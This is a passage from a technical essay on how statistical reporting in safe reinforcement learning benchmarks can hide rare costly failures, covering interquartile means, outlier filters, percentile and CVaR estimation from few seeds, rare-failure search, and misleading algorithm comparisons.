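In the earlier example of 20 runs, 16 policies have a mean cost of 10 and four have a mean cost of 300. The overall mean is (16 × 10 + 4 × 300)/20 = 68, far above the budget of 25. To compute the interquartile mean, the researcher discards the five lowest and five highest costs. The five highest include all four bad policies, so the remaining ten costs are all 10 and the interquartile mean is 10.

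The table below varies the number of bad policies and adds the bootstrap interval for the interquartile mean. Because only two costs are possible, the probability of drawing each number of bad policies in a resample determines the interval exactly.

| Bad policies out of 20 | Mean | Interquartile mean | 95% bootstrap interval for the interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 to 10 |
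| 2 | 39 | 10 | 10 to 10 |
| 4 | 68 | 10 | 10 to 97 |
| 6 | 97 | 39 | 10 to 155 |

With four bad policies, the interval at least reflects the failures, because some resamples contain eight bad policies, and three of those remain after the researcher discards the top five. If only two policies are bad, the interquartile mean and its interval are the same as for an algorithm that never fails, even though the ordinary mean is over budget and a tenth of the policies have 12 times the permitted cost. Raising the bad policies' cost from 300 to 1,000 would not change the interquartile mean or its interval.

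When researchers pool runs across tasks, the discarded quarter can include every run from some tasks. On a benchmark with 24 tasks, an algorithm could exceed the budget in every run on six of them without affecting its interquartile mean, as long as those runs had the highest costs.

Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean for comparing overall skill, where extreme scores can distort the ordinary mean. On the Atari game James Bond, for example, two algorithms scored more than 50 times as high as an average human, which raised their mean over 55 games without showing that they were better at the other 54. Agarwal and colleagues also recommended reporting score distributions alongside the interquartile mean, and those would clearly show the four bad policies. This criticism applies when a researcher uses the interquartile mean for cost and reports it alone.

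Another of their measures, the optimality gap, is easier to adapt to safety. It is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score, with no credit for exceeding it. A version for cost would average the amount by which policies exceed the budget, counting policies within the budget as zero. Every unsafe policy would then add to the total, and safe policies couldn't cancel out the excess. For the 20 runs, this average is (4 × 275)/20 = 55.

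### Points beyond three standard deviations

The interquartile mean discards data by a published rule that readers can take into account. Researchers may also remove outliers before they plot or summarize their results, as in an example in the documentation of OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents the library as a common framework for the field, so its practices may influence other researchers.

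OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares seven algorithms in two figures, each covering four tasks. According to the captions, the figures use all episodic rewards and costs from five seeds over 10 million training steps, with points "over 3 standard deviations" filtered out. This filter cannot have removed entire training runs, because none of five values can lie more than 3 standard deviations from their mean.

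Among n values, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. A value reaches this limit when all the others are equal. For costs of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100, the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 44.7, so the outlier is 80/44.7 = 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. Replacing 100 with a million would give the same result, because the outlier raises the standard deviation in proportion to its own distance from the mean. A value can be more than three standard deviations from the mean only if there are at least 11 values.

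The filter must therefore apply to something more numerous than runs. OmniSafe's benchmark page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, lists five seeds, each trained for 500 rounds of 20,000 steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps, that makes 10,000 training episodes per run and 50,000 in all. Since the captions refer to episodic costs, the filter probably removes either individual episodes or the averages of small groups of episodes. The developers do not specify whether they calculate the standard deviation for each run, for each algorithm or for all the data together.

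Removing episodes can hide all of a policy's cost. In the 90-and-10 example, the ten episodes with a cost of 100 are exactly three standard deviations above the mean, so the filter keeps them. With nine bad episodes instead of ten, the mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 28.6, so the cutoff is 94.9. The filter then removes all nine, leaving only episodes with no cost. In general, if episodes have either no cost or one fixed cost, the filter removes every bad episode when they make up less than a tenth of the total.

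This is a particular problem because OmniSafe evaluates the algorithms partly by their "Extremes, i.e., the maximum constraint violation", and the figures show only the highest cost that passed the filter. If the developers calculate a separate cutoff for each algorithm, the filter could also distort the comparison. An algorithm with erratic costs has a large standard deviation and therefore a high cutoff, so the filter would keep many of its bad episodes. But it would remove the rare severe episodes of a usually steady algorithm, whose cutoff is low, making that algorithm look safer relative to the erratic one than it was.

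The filter may have been meant only to make the plots easier to read. PPO-Lagrangian, which the developers describe as prone to large violations, may well have the worst extremes in the unfiltered data too, but the figures cannot confirm this.

The developers mention no filter for the tables on the OmniSafe benchmark page, where large costs are visible. On PointGoal2, P3O has a cost of 65.84 ± 195.76. Another table on the page identifies the second number as a standard deviation. If it is one here too, it can't be the standard deviation of five run averages, because costs are never negative and the standard deviation of n nonnegative values is at most √n times their mean. For five values the limit is 2.24 times the mean, and P3O's figure is 2.97 times. The ± must therefore include variation between episodes, so readers cannot use it to tell how much the five policies differ.

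## What a small sample can say about the tail

A small sample may contain nothing from the tail, so even a researcher who keeps every run and episode can miss it. Papers on safe reinforcement learning often train only three, five or ten policies per algorithm, and the chance that these include a rare bad one is easy to calculate.

### The chance of seeing the tail at all

Let p be the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5% of the policies an algorithm produces. One random draw misses this fraction with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one draw comes from the worst fraction is therefore

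1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Independent draws | Worst 10% | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 18% |
| 59 | 99.8% | 95% | 45% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 63% |

A researcher needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one outcome from the worst 5%. The worst 10% requires 29 runs, and the worst 1% requires 299. For a small tail fraction p, the number of runs needed is about 3/p.

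The formula works for any distribution, as long as the draws are independent. If 8% of an algorithm's policies fail, as when Bates and colleagues found two failures among 25, an experiment with five runs has a 66% chance of containing no failure. On the pendulum task where about 30% of PPO runs failed, that chance would still be 17%.

A similar argument shows how far into the tail the worst of five runs is likely to be. Suppose the researcher trains a sixth policy. Each of the six is equally likely to be the worst, so the sixth has a one-in-six chance of being worse than the other five. On average, then, a sixth of the policies the algorithm could produce are worse than the worst of five, which puts the highest cost among five runs at only about the 83rd percentile.

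### An interval for the 95th percentile

Statisticians can calculate a confidence interval for a percentile without assuming the distribution's shape. They sort the observations, which are then called order statistics, and work out how many are likely to exceed the percentile.

Let q be the true 95th percentile of cost over policies. Each run has a 5% chance of exceeding q, so the number of runs out of 100 that exceed it follows a binomial distribution with a mean of five. With the costs in ascending order, the 99th is below q only if fewer than two runs exceed q, which has a probability of 3.7%. The 90th is above q only if more than ten runs exceed q, which has a probability of 1.1%. The interval from the 90th to the 99th cost therefore contains q with 95% confidence.

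*Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives a general rule for one-sided limits. Applied to cost, a 95% upper limit on q is the kth-lowest cost, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

P(B ≤ k − 1) ≥ 0.95,

and B is a binomial count of n draws with probability 0.95 each. With five runs, the largest possible k is 5, and the probability on the left is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. No run qualifies, so the upper limit is infinite, or 1,000 in a task where cost cannot exceed 1,000. For the same reason, five runs give no finite 95% interval for the 5th percentile of return, because the lower limit is missing. They cannot quite manage it for the median either, since the range from the lowest to the highest of five values contains the median with only 93.75% confidence.

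Five runs do give a lower confidence limit on the 95th percentile, q, so they can show that an algorithm's tail is bad. In the earlier example, the five policies had mean costs of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The second-highest cost is above q only if at least two of the five runs exceed q, which has a probability of 2.3%. The researcher can therefore be about 98% confident that q is at least 25. The runs provide no evidence about whether q is 30 or 1,000, so they cannot show that the tail is acceptable.

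In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) apply a limit of this kind to the episodes of a fixed robot policy. They trace the limit to 1945 and say that many practitioners seem unaware of it.

A researcher can get a finite limit from five runs by assuming a shape for the distribution of costs. If policy costs follow a bell curve, the 95% upper limit on the 95th percentile is the mean plus 4.2 standard deviations, or 53 in this example. However, Tanaka and Mahmood found significant departures from a bell curve in about two-thirds of their sets of 100 runs, and five runs are too few to check whether the assumption holds.

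### What the software prints

Statistical software still calculates a 95th percentile from five runs. By default, NumPy and R interpolate between the two highest costs, giving 0.8 times the highest plus 0.2 times the second highest. For the five policies above, that is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 25 = 29. Likewise, the 5th percentile of five returns is 0.8 times the worst return plus 0.2 times the second worst.

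The reported 95th percentile cannot exceed the highest observed cost. If costs vary continuously, the highest cost in five runs is below the true 95th percentile 77% of the time, so the reported percentile is too low at least that often, whatever the algorithm.

With 20 runs, the same rule gives most of the weight to the second-highest cost. If 19 policies have a mean cost of 10 and one has a mean cost of 300, the software gives a 95th percentile of 24.5, which is just within a budget of 25.

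With 20 or fewer runs, CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.05 is just the cost of the worst run, here 30. A second run enters the average only when there are at least 21. If a table lists a 95th percentile of 29, a CVaR of 30 and a maximum of 30, all three values depend almost entirely on one policy, so they are not three independent measurements of the tail.

One published formula for CVaR doesn't work for so few runs. For n runs and a tail fraction α, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) defines the percentile as the cost at rank nα from the top, rounded down. With fewer than 20 runs at α = 0.05, that rank is zero, so no run has it. With five runs, a programmer who substituted the highest cost, 30, would divide it by nα = 0.25 and report a CVaR of 120, four times the worst cost in the data.

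### Why the bootstrap fails at the extremes

Researchers often turn to the bootstrap when they have no formula for an interval. For the highest cost, resampling can never go beyond the observed worst, and it repeats that worst far too often. A resample of n runs omits the worst one with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, so it includes it with probability

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ.

The chance that a resample includes the highest observed cost is 67% for five runs, 65% for ten and 63% for 100. For the five policies above, the highest cost is 30 in 67% of resamples, 25 in another 25%, and 20 in most of the rest, so the middle 95% of the results runs from 20 to 30. If the researcher repeated the experiment with five new runs, the highest cost would almost never be exactly 30 again. Training more policies doesn't help, because the 67% only falls to about 63%.

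*moonboot* (2024), which describes a software package for alternative bootstraps, uses the maximum of a uniform distribution as a test case, an example it credits to Bickel and colleagues (1997). Suppose policy costs were spread evenly between zero and an unknown limit. The chance that five runs all stay below 55% of the limit is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. If the highest of the five costs is 30, the 95% upper bound on the limit is therefore about 55, but the bootstrap interval stops at 30.

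The package addresses this by drawing resamples smaller than the original sample and rescaling the results. With 100 runs and resamples of ten, the worst run appears in only about 10% of resamples. *MISS* (2018), a paper on choosing sample sizes for data analysis, suggests replacing the maximum with a slightly less extreme percentile. This works for large samples. *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index* (2020) proves that the ordinary bootstrap works for intermediate order statistics, which lie in the tail but have more and more observations beyond them as the sample grows.

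Five runs are too few for a reliable bootstrap interval for the 95th percentile of cost. The interval stops at the highest observed cost, so it contains the true value at most 23% of the time, even if the researcher labels it a 95% interval.

### The sampling error of CVaR

Researchers have more data when they measure the tail of one policy's episodes, but still less than the number of episodes suggests. For example, Tetteh and Fleming's CVaR for a policy is an average of only ten of the policy's 100 episodes.

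For a large sample of independent episodes, the standard error of CVaR is approximately

√( (s² + (1 − α)(CVaR − q)²) / (nα) ),

where s is the standard deviation of costs within the tail and q is the percentile at which the tail begins. The denominator nα is the number of tail episodes, here ten. The term with CVaR − q arises because 100 episodes rarely include exactly ten from the policy's true worst tenth. They usually include somewhere between five and 16.

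Suppose the tail begins at a cost of 60, averages 140, and has a standard deviation of 60. With ten tail episodes, the standard error of the tail average is √((3,600 + 5,760)/10) = 30.6, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 80 to 200. The formula is only approximate with so few tail episodes. Testing the policy for 1,000 episodes would reduce the standard error to 9.7.

The estimate also tends to be too low. The CVaR formula uses the cutoff that minimises the result, and fitting that cutoff to a sample gives a lower value, on average, than using the true cutoff. If policy costs were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the true CVaR of the worst 5% would be 97.5, but the estimate would average 83.3 with five runs and 95.2 with 20.

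The sample size needed to estimate CVaR depends heavily on how quickly extreme costs become rare. Suppose that one episode in 100,000 has a cost of a million. These episodes barely change the 95th percentile, but they add 200 to the CVaR of the worst 5% (1,000,000 × 0.00001/0.05). A sample of 1,000 episodes has a 99% chance of containing none of them, and the episodes it does contain would not reveal that the estimate leaves out this 200.

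This is why mathematicians can guarantee the accuracy of a percentile estimate under weaker assumptions than they need for CVaR. These guarantees, called concentration bounds, limit the probability that an estimate is wrong by more than a stated amount. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) gives a bound for percentiles that holds for any distribution. Its CVaR bound requires a light tail, meaning that the probability of extreme costs falls at least exponentially.

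Prashanth and colleagues cover both kinds of tail. For a light tail and a small error ε, their bound on the probability of a larger error shrinks like

exp(−c n α² ε²),

where c depends on the distribution. To halve the error with the same confidence, a researcher needs four times as many episodes. Halving the tail fraction also takes four times as many, if c stays the same. Heavy tails can be much more expensive. If the average of C^r is finite for some power r between 1 and 2, the exponents become r/(r − 1) instead of 2. Halving the error then takes eight times as many episodes when r is 1.5, and 64 times as many when r is 1.2. The heavy-tail method also discards very large costs early in the sample, and the researcher must know a limit on the average of C^r in advance.

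Episodes in the Goal task cannot cost more than 1,000, so their tail is technically light. But the range from 0 to 1,000 is so wide compared with a budget of 25 that a guarantee still takes a lot of data. The bound in *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* requires at least

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2α²)

observations, where δ is the permitted probability of error. At 95% confidence, this is 150 for the worst tenth and 600 for the worst 5%. With 100 episodes, the method has to allow for the possibility that it has underestimated the share of maximum-cost episodes by up to 12 percentage points. That would fill the entire worst tenth, so the upper limit on CVaR would be 1,000.

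### Twenty seeds in CRAX

The number of runs a researcher needs also depends on the algorithm and the task. To measure this for the CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. They calculated the half-width of the 95% confidence interval around the mean final score, as a percentage of that mean, and averaged it over algorithms and over reward and cost. The average half-width was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

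Confidence intervals typically narrow quickly over the first few runs. The usual formula for a 95% interval multiplies the standard error by 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three and 2.8 for five, because so few runs give a poor estimate of the spread. Tomilin and colleagues found that the intervals narrowed slowly after five seeds, so they used ten in their main experiments. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on the easiest tasks, such as Point Goal, but still about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway.

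An interval computed from only a few seeds can be misleadingly narrow. On Point Push and Reacher Reach, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A researcher who stopped at three would have been too confident in the average. The hardest tasks still had half-widths of about 30% with 20 seeds, which Tomilin and colleagues attribute to occasional runs in which the agent fails to learn a useful policy.

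The advice that seeds beyond the fifth bring little benefit is reasonable for estimating an average on most tasks, but not for estimating the tail. A tail statistic is meant to detect the occasional failed runs on the hard tasks, and going from five runs to 20 raises the chance of including at least one of the worst 5% of policies from 23% to 64%.

Fast simulators make larger experiments more practical. On Reacher Reach, one PPO run of 500 million steps takes 13 minutes on a single H100 GPU, so 59 runs would take about 13 hours. That is manageable for one algorithm on one task, but much less so for a full benchmark.

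### No violations in 100 episodes

The coverage formula also gives the best-known limit on a rare event. Suppose a policy stays within budget in all of its n evaluation episodes. If its true violation rate were v, a result this good would have probability (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for v gives a 95% upper limit on the violation rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 100 episodes produce no violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation probability is 2.95%. The limit rises to 4.7% with one violation and 6.2% with two. These figures come from the one-sided Clopper–Pearson method, a standard interval for proportions. Vincent and colleagues show that this method is equivalent to their own bound on failure probability.

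After 100 episodes without any cost, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of episodes with a cost is still nearly 3%. If each of those episodes could cost 1,000, the mean could be as high as 29.5, over the budget of 25, and the worst tenth of episodes could average 295. This case is extreme, and someone who knows that the robot cannot stay inside a hazard for long could justify a lower maximum cost per episode.

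Tetteh and Fleming recorded 200 episodes within budget for one OQ-SAC policy on HalfCheetah, which puts an upper limit of about 1.5% on that policy's violation rate. But conclusions about the algorithm depend on the number of training runs. If three runs all produce safe policies, the same formula allows up to 63% of the algorithm's policies to be unsafe. The limit falls to 45% with five safe policies and 26% with ten.

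The confidence level is also wrong if the researcher tests several policies and reports only the best result. Suppose ten policies each violate the budget in 3% of episodes. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 100 episodes without a violation, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 39%. Vincent and colleagues show that choosing among policies requires a correction. The Bonferroni correction, a simple one, divides the permitted 5% error by the number of policies, which here raises the upper limit on the violation rate from 2.95% to 5.2%.

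### Why the worst case gets worse with testing

Running more episodes can raise the highest observed cost but never lower it, so the maximum depends on the number of episodes as well as the policy. If a researcher doubles the number of episodes, there is a 50% chance of a new maximum, ignoring ties, because the highest cost is equally likely to fall in either half.

How much the record rises depends on the tail. Suppose that costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20, so that high costs become steadily rarer but have no upper limit:

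| Episodes tested | Average highest cost | True 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 | 60 |
| 100 | 104 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 60 |

The policy is the same in every row, but each tenfold increase in the number of test episodes adds about 46 to the highest cost. An estimate of the 95th percentile would settle near 60. Anyone who reports a worst case therefore needs to report the number of episodes too. If one laboratory tests a policy for 100 episodes and another tests an identical policy for 1,000, the second has a 91% chance of finding the higher maximum.

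The observed worst case is still useful because it shows that a cost that high is possible. But if the highest observed cost is 50, an episode with a cost of 900 may still be possible, and the researcher can't calculate from random testing how much higher the true worst case is without knowing something about the tail.

### Searching for rare failures

If an agent fails rarely enough, random testing may find no failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of this in deep reinforcement learning. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling and a simulated car to drive without hitting a wall. Each humanoid episode started in a random pose, and each driving episode used a random track.

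They then compared three ways of choosing the starting pose or track. The first was random testing. The second replayed the starting conditions that had led to failures during training, and fell back on random testing when these ran out. The third was a search guided by a neural network that predicted failures. The table shows the expected number of episodes before the first failure, as a median over five agents:

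| Task | Random testing | Replay | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | no better than random | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

The agent fell once every 110,000 episodes, so a test of 1,000 random episodes would find a fall less than 1% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would require about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent was trained on. Random testing would take an average of 77 hours to find a fall, while the search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

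The finished humanoid almost never fell, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on records from earlier in the agent's training, when falls were much more common. They then drew 10,000 random poses, used the predictor to pick the one most likely to cause a fall, and simulated only that one, repeating the process until the humanoid fell. The poses came from the same distribution as in random testing, so any failure they found could also occur in an ordinary evaluation.

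The method relies on the finished agent failing in ways similar to its earlier versions. If training has replaced the old weaknesses with a new one, the search may miss it. Replaying past failures is even more vulnerable to this problem. After training, one humanoid agent still fell from some starting poses, but from none of those that had caused falls during training.

The experiment also shows why a record of zero failures is a poor basis for choosing a policy. Uesato and colleagues tried to find the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, taken from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Using the predictor, they selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would choose on average. Taking the last version would not have worked well either, because reliability did not improve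 steadily during training.

In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) applied worst-case search outside robotics. They tested three learned controllers for computer networks, which choose video quality, control congestion and distribute work among servers. They searched for conditions in which the learned controller did much worse than the best of several established methods, because a search for the lowest performance would mostly find broken networks in which no controller could do well. They found cases in which the controllers lost 43% to 64% of the achievable performance.

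These performance gaps were 1.57 to 6 times as large as those found by the strongest competing search methods. The worst recorded case therefore depends on the quality of the search as well as the number of random tests. Hè and colleagues prove that their result is close to the true worst case if both the search and the comparison method are nearly optimal, but neither condition is easy to verify for a real network. A successful search proves that a failure exists but does not show how often it would occur in normal use.

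### Estimating how often rare failures occur

A researcher needs to see many failures to measure a failure rate accurately. With random testing, the relative error of the estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 failures. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), the baseline policy for a Go2, a four-legged robot, fails in about 0.036% of simulated episodes, so 100 failures would take about 280,000 episodes. Corso, Kim and colleagues calculate in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) that the same accuracy would take 100 billion episodes for a failure rate of one in a billion.

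Importance sampling reduces this number by testing difficult situations more often than they naturally occur and then correcting for it. If p(x) is the natural probability of a situation x and g(x) is the probability of testing it, each failure counts with a weight of

w(x) = p(x)/g(x).

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failures, divided by the number of tests.

Suppose one starting pose in 1,000 is difficult, and the robot falls from 40% of difficult poses but never from ordinary ones. Its true failure rate is 0.04%. In 1,000 random tests, the researcher would expect 0.4 falls and see none about two-thirds of the time. If half of the 1,000 tests use difficult poses instead, the researcher would expect 200 falls. Each fall has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 200 × 0.002/1,000, again 0.04%.

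Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor for importance sampling, testing some poses and tracks more often than others. For driving, this method needed 750 episodes to have a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000.

The correction works only if the tests cover every kind of failure. In an experiment by Corso and colleagues, a controller had to keep a pendulum upright against random disturbances that could make it fall left or right. One version of their method learned a single way of producing disturbances, and usually found falls in only one direction. Over ten trials, its estimates of the failure rate were too low by 51% on average, but the standard deviation was only two percentage points, so the results would have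 looked very precise on their own. When the method learned two ways of producing disturbances, each specialised in one direction, and the average error fell to 10%.

One safeguard, called a defensive mixture, is to draw some of the tests from the natural distribution. If at least a tenth of the tests come from it, no weight can exceed ten, which limits how much a single unexpected failure can change the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses bounded weights of this kind to calculate a high-confidence limit on a rare failure probability. However, natural tests of a reliable policy rarely produce a failure, and Corso and colleagues found that the safeguard did not improve their estimates in the pendulum experiment. A small sample can also still miss failures that the search has overlooked. If 100 natural tests produce no failures, the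 upper limit on the probability of such failures is still about 3%.

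## How percentile reporting misleads comparisons

A comparison of two algorithms relies on a small sample from each, and one sample may include rare failures that the other misses. A difference in their tail statistics can therefore be due to chance. It can also come from the researcher's choice of statistic, or from training and testing the two algorithms differently.

### Identical algorithms that look different

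Suppose two algorithms are identical, and each produces an unsafe policy in 20% of training runs. A researcher trains five policies with each. An algorithm shows no failures with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328 and at least one with probability 0.672, so the chance that exactly one of the two shows failures is

2 × 0.328 × 0.672 = 0.44.

If safe policies have a mean cost of 10 and unsafe ones a mean cost of 300, the default percentile rule in NumPy and R gives a 95th percentile of 10 for one algorithm and at least 242 for the other. The two algorithms are copies of the same program, but a reader would see a large difference in safety between them.

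More runs help, but how many the researcher needs depends on how rare the failures are:

| Runs per algorithm | Failures in only one, if each fails in 20% of runs | Failures in only one, if each fails in 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 24% |
| 5 | 44% | 35% |
| 10 | 19% | 48% |
| 20 | 2% | 46% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 1% |

For rarer failures, increasing the number of runs from three to ten makes a false contrast between two algorithms more likely, because three runs usually miss both algorithms' failures.

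A standard check is Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur if the failures fell among the runs at random. With five runs each, this probability is 17% for zero failures against three. It drops below the customary 5% threshold only when the split is zero against four, where it is 4.8%.

Real training runs can mislead in the same way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained the algorithm TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves seemed to come from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over training gave a p-value of 0.0016. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the algorithms were identical.) There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of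 five, so one striking split does not show how often this happens. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) plots two "famous" algorithms on HalfCheetah whose curves look different, then shows that their performance is the same.

Summaries over many tasks can also mislead. When Agarwal and colleagues compared separate sets of runs of the same Atari algorithm, SPR, the median scores could differ by 20% even with 100 runs in each set. The best protection is to train more policies and report an interval for the difference between the algorithms. This interval will be wide when there are few runs.

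### Choosing the percentile that wins

Even with unlimited data, the winner may depend on the percentile. Consider two policies with these costs:

| Percentile of cost | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | 20 | 35 |
| 95th | 30 | 40 |
| 99th | 400 | 60 |

A researcher who reports the 90th percentile would conclude that A is safer and that only A is within the budget of 25. At the 95th percentile, A still has the lower cost, but both policies exceed the budget. At the 99th percentile, A's cost is more than six times B's.

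The same figures put bounds on the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. For A, this average is at least (5 × 20 + 4 × 30 + 1 × 400)/10 = 62. For B, it is at most (5 × 40 + 4 × 60 + 1 × M)/10 = 44 + M/10, where M is the average cost of B's worst 1%. B therefore has the lower average whenever M is below 180. B would probably rank better in a paper that reported this average, the CVaR, while A would rank better in one that reported the 95th percentile.

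The disagreement arises because the two distributions cross. If A's cost were lower than B's at every percentile, its mean and CVaR would be lower too. Agarwal and colleagues note that this condition, called stochastic dominance, is rare on benchmarks with many tasks. On Atari, for example, the algorithm IQN seems better than Rainbow at reaching scores of at least twice the human average, but worse at reaching lower thresholds.

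In safe reinforcement learning, too, one policy can have a lower median cost than another but much higher costs in the tail. When Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, the policy trained with eight hazards stayed within budget in 34% of episodes, and the one trained with 16 did so in 63%. The median cost was therefore over budget with eight hazards and within it with 16. But the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 177 with eight hazards and 397 with 16. This comparison is between two versions of a task, with one training run each, rather than between algorithms.

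Crossing biases the comparison when a researcher picks the percentile after seeing the results. Suppose again that two algorithms are identical, with five runs each and no tied costs. The researcher sorts both sets of costs and compares them rank by rank, starting with the lowest of each. With n runs each, the probability that the new algorithm has the higher cost at all n ranks is only 1/(n + 1). With five runs, it therefore has the lower cost at one or more ranks in five experiments out of six. If two identical policies are each tested for 100 episodes, the chance of finding a favourable rank is 99%.

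A researcher who chose only among tail percentiles would have less freedom, but the choice could still bias the comparison. If the researcher could report either the highest or the second-highest of five costs, the new algorithm would win at least one of the two comparisons 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the researcher had chosen one in advance. Researchers can avoid this bias by naming the percentile before the experiment, and they can plot the whole distribution so that readers can check the others.

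### Safe on every seed

Tetteh and Fleming use a strict rule for their verdicts. They call a method safe on a task only if the worst tenth of episodes averages at most 25 for every policy they trained. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, this produced the following result:

| Method | Policies that passed | 95% interval for the true pass rate | Mean return | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OQ-SAC, their own method | 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% | 1,617 | Not safe on every seed |
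| SAC-Lagrangian | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% | 1,273 | Safe on every seed |

The intervals, calculated here by the exact Clopper–Pearson method, are nearly the same. A method that passes on 80% of seeds has a 51% chance of passing on all three seeds (0.8³), but only a 33% chance of passing on all five (0.8⁵). The rule therefore penalises a method for having more runs. If the two methods were equally reliable, a single failure among the eight policies would be in the group of five 62.5% of the time.

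Tetteh and Fleming might have reached the opposite conclusion if they had trained only three OQ-SAC policies instead of five. One of the five failed, and four of the ten possible sets of three leave it out. The policy that failed was also close to passing. Its worst ten episodes had an average cost of 28.3, against a limit of 25. An average of ten episodes is imprecise enough that another 100 test episodes could have put the policy within the limit.

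Tetteh and Fleming disclose the number of seeds, the number that passed and the failing value, and they plot every locomotion policy separately. The rule worked against their own method. It is a reasonable guard against averages that hide a bad policy, but a reader who remembers only the verdict would think the experiment found SAC-Lagrangian more reliable on this task.

A pass-or-fail verdict also omits the size of a failure. PPO-Lagrangian failed on at least one seed in all four locomotion tasks. On HalfCheetah, the worst tenth averaged 581 over three policies. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it averaged only 15, with a standard deviation of 8, so none of the three values can be much above 27. One of the Ant policies must therefore have exceeded the budget by less than 3, yet the verdict is the same as on HalfCheetah.

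The CRAX results contain a similar case, with a limit on mean cost. On the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS had a reward of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, while PPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. PPO-Lagrangian won the task because Tomilin and colleagues count only costs below 25 as safe. The 0.2 difference in cost is far too small to be meaningful, since the confidence intervals on this task extend about 5% on either side of the mean, or roughly 1.25 for a cost of 25.

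Verdicts of this kind need the same number of runs for every method, and a table should give each run's value beside the verdict.

### Low costs from agents that do nothing

No percentile of cost can distinguish a robot that stands still outside every hazard from one that does its job perfectly.

The box-pushing task PointPush1, mentioned earlier, shows the problem in practice. With PPO-Lagrangian added, Tetteh and Fleming's results were:

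| Method | Mean return | Mean cost | Average of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.6 | 49 | 396 |

SAC-Lagrangian's tail cost is about one-fifth of PPO-Lagrangian's. But no method achieved much at the task, so a safety ranking based on tail cost mostly compares unsuccessful methods.

On Ant, ranking by tail cost would favour a policy that fails at the task over one that succeeds. WCSAC's worst tenth had an average cost of 4.5, slightly better than SAC-Lagrangian's 6.1, and both methods passed on every seed. But WCSAC's mean return was −683, while SAC-Lagrangian's was 2,909. Tetteh and Fleming print the returns next to the costs, so readers can see the problem.

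Summary tables can hide how little reward a safe algorithm earned. At the hardest level of Spider Lift in CRAX, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four of its feet off the floor. Five of the constrained algorithms had mean costs between 1.1 and 1.6, so they counted as safe, but their rewards were between 0.0 and 0.1. Unconstrained PPO earned 15.6, at a cost of 136. P3O had the highest reward among the safe algorithms, so one of its eight wins across the benchmark is for a reward of 0.1. Tomilin and colleagues publish the reward for every task, but someone who reads only the count of wins would not know how low this one was.

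Measures of spread between runs have the same weakness, which is why Tanaka and Mahmood left 27 of their 48 tasks out of the comparison described earlier. PPO fell below their return threshold on 26 tasks, SAC on 24, TD-MPC2 on 19 and TD-MPC on 17. Including the excluded tasks would have given the algorithms that failed most often credit for consistency.

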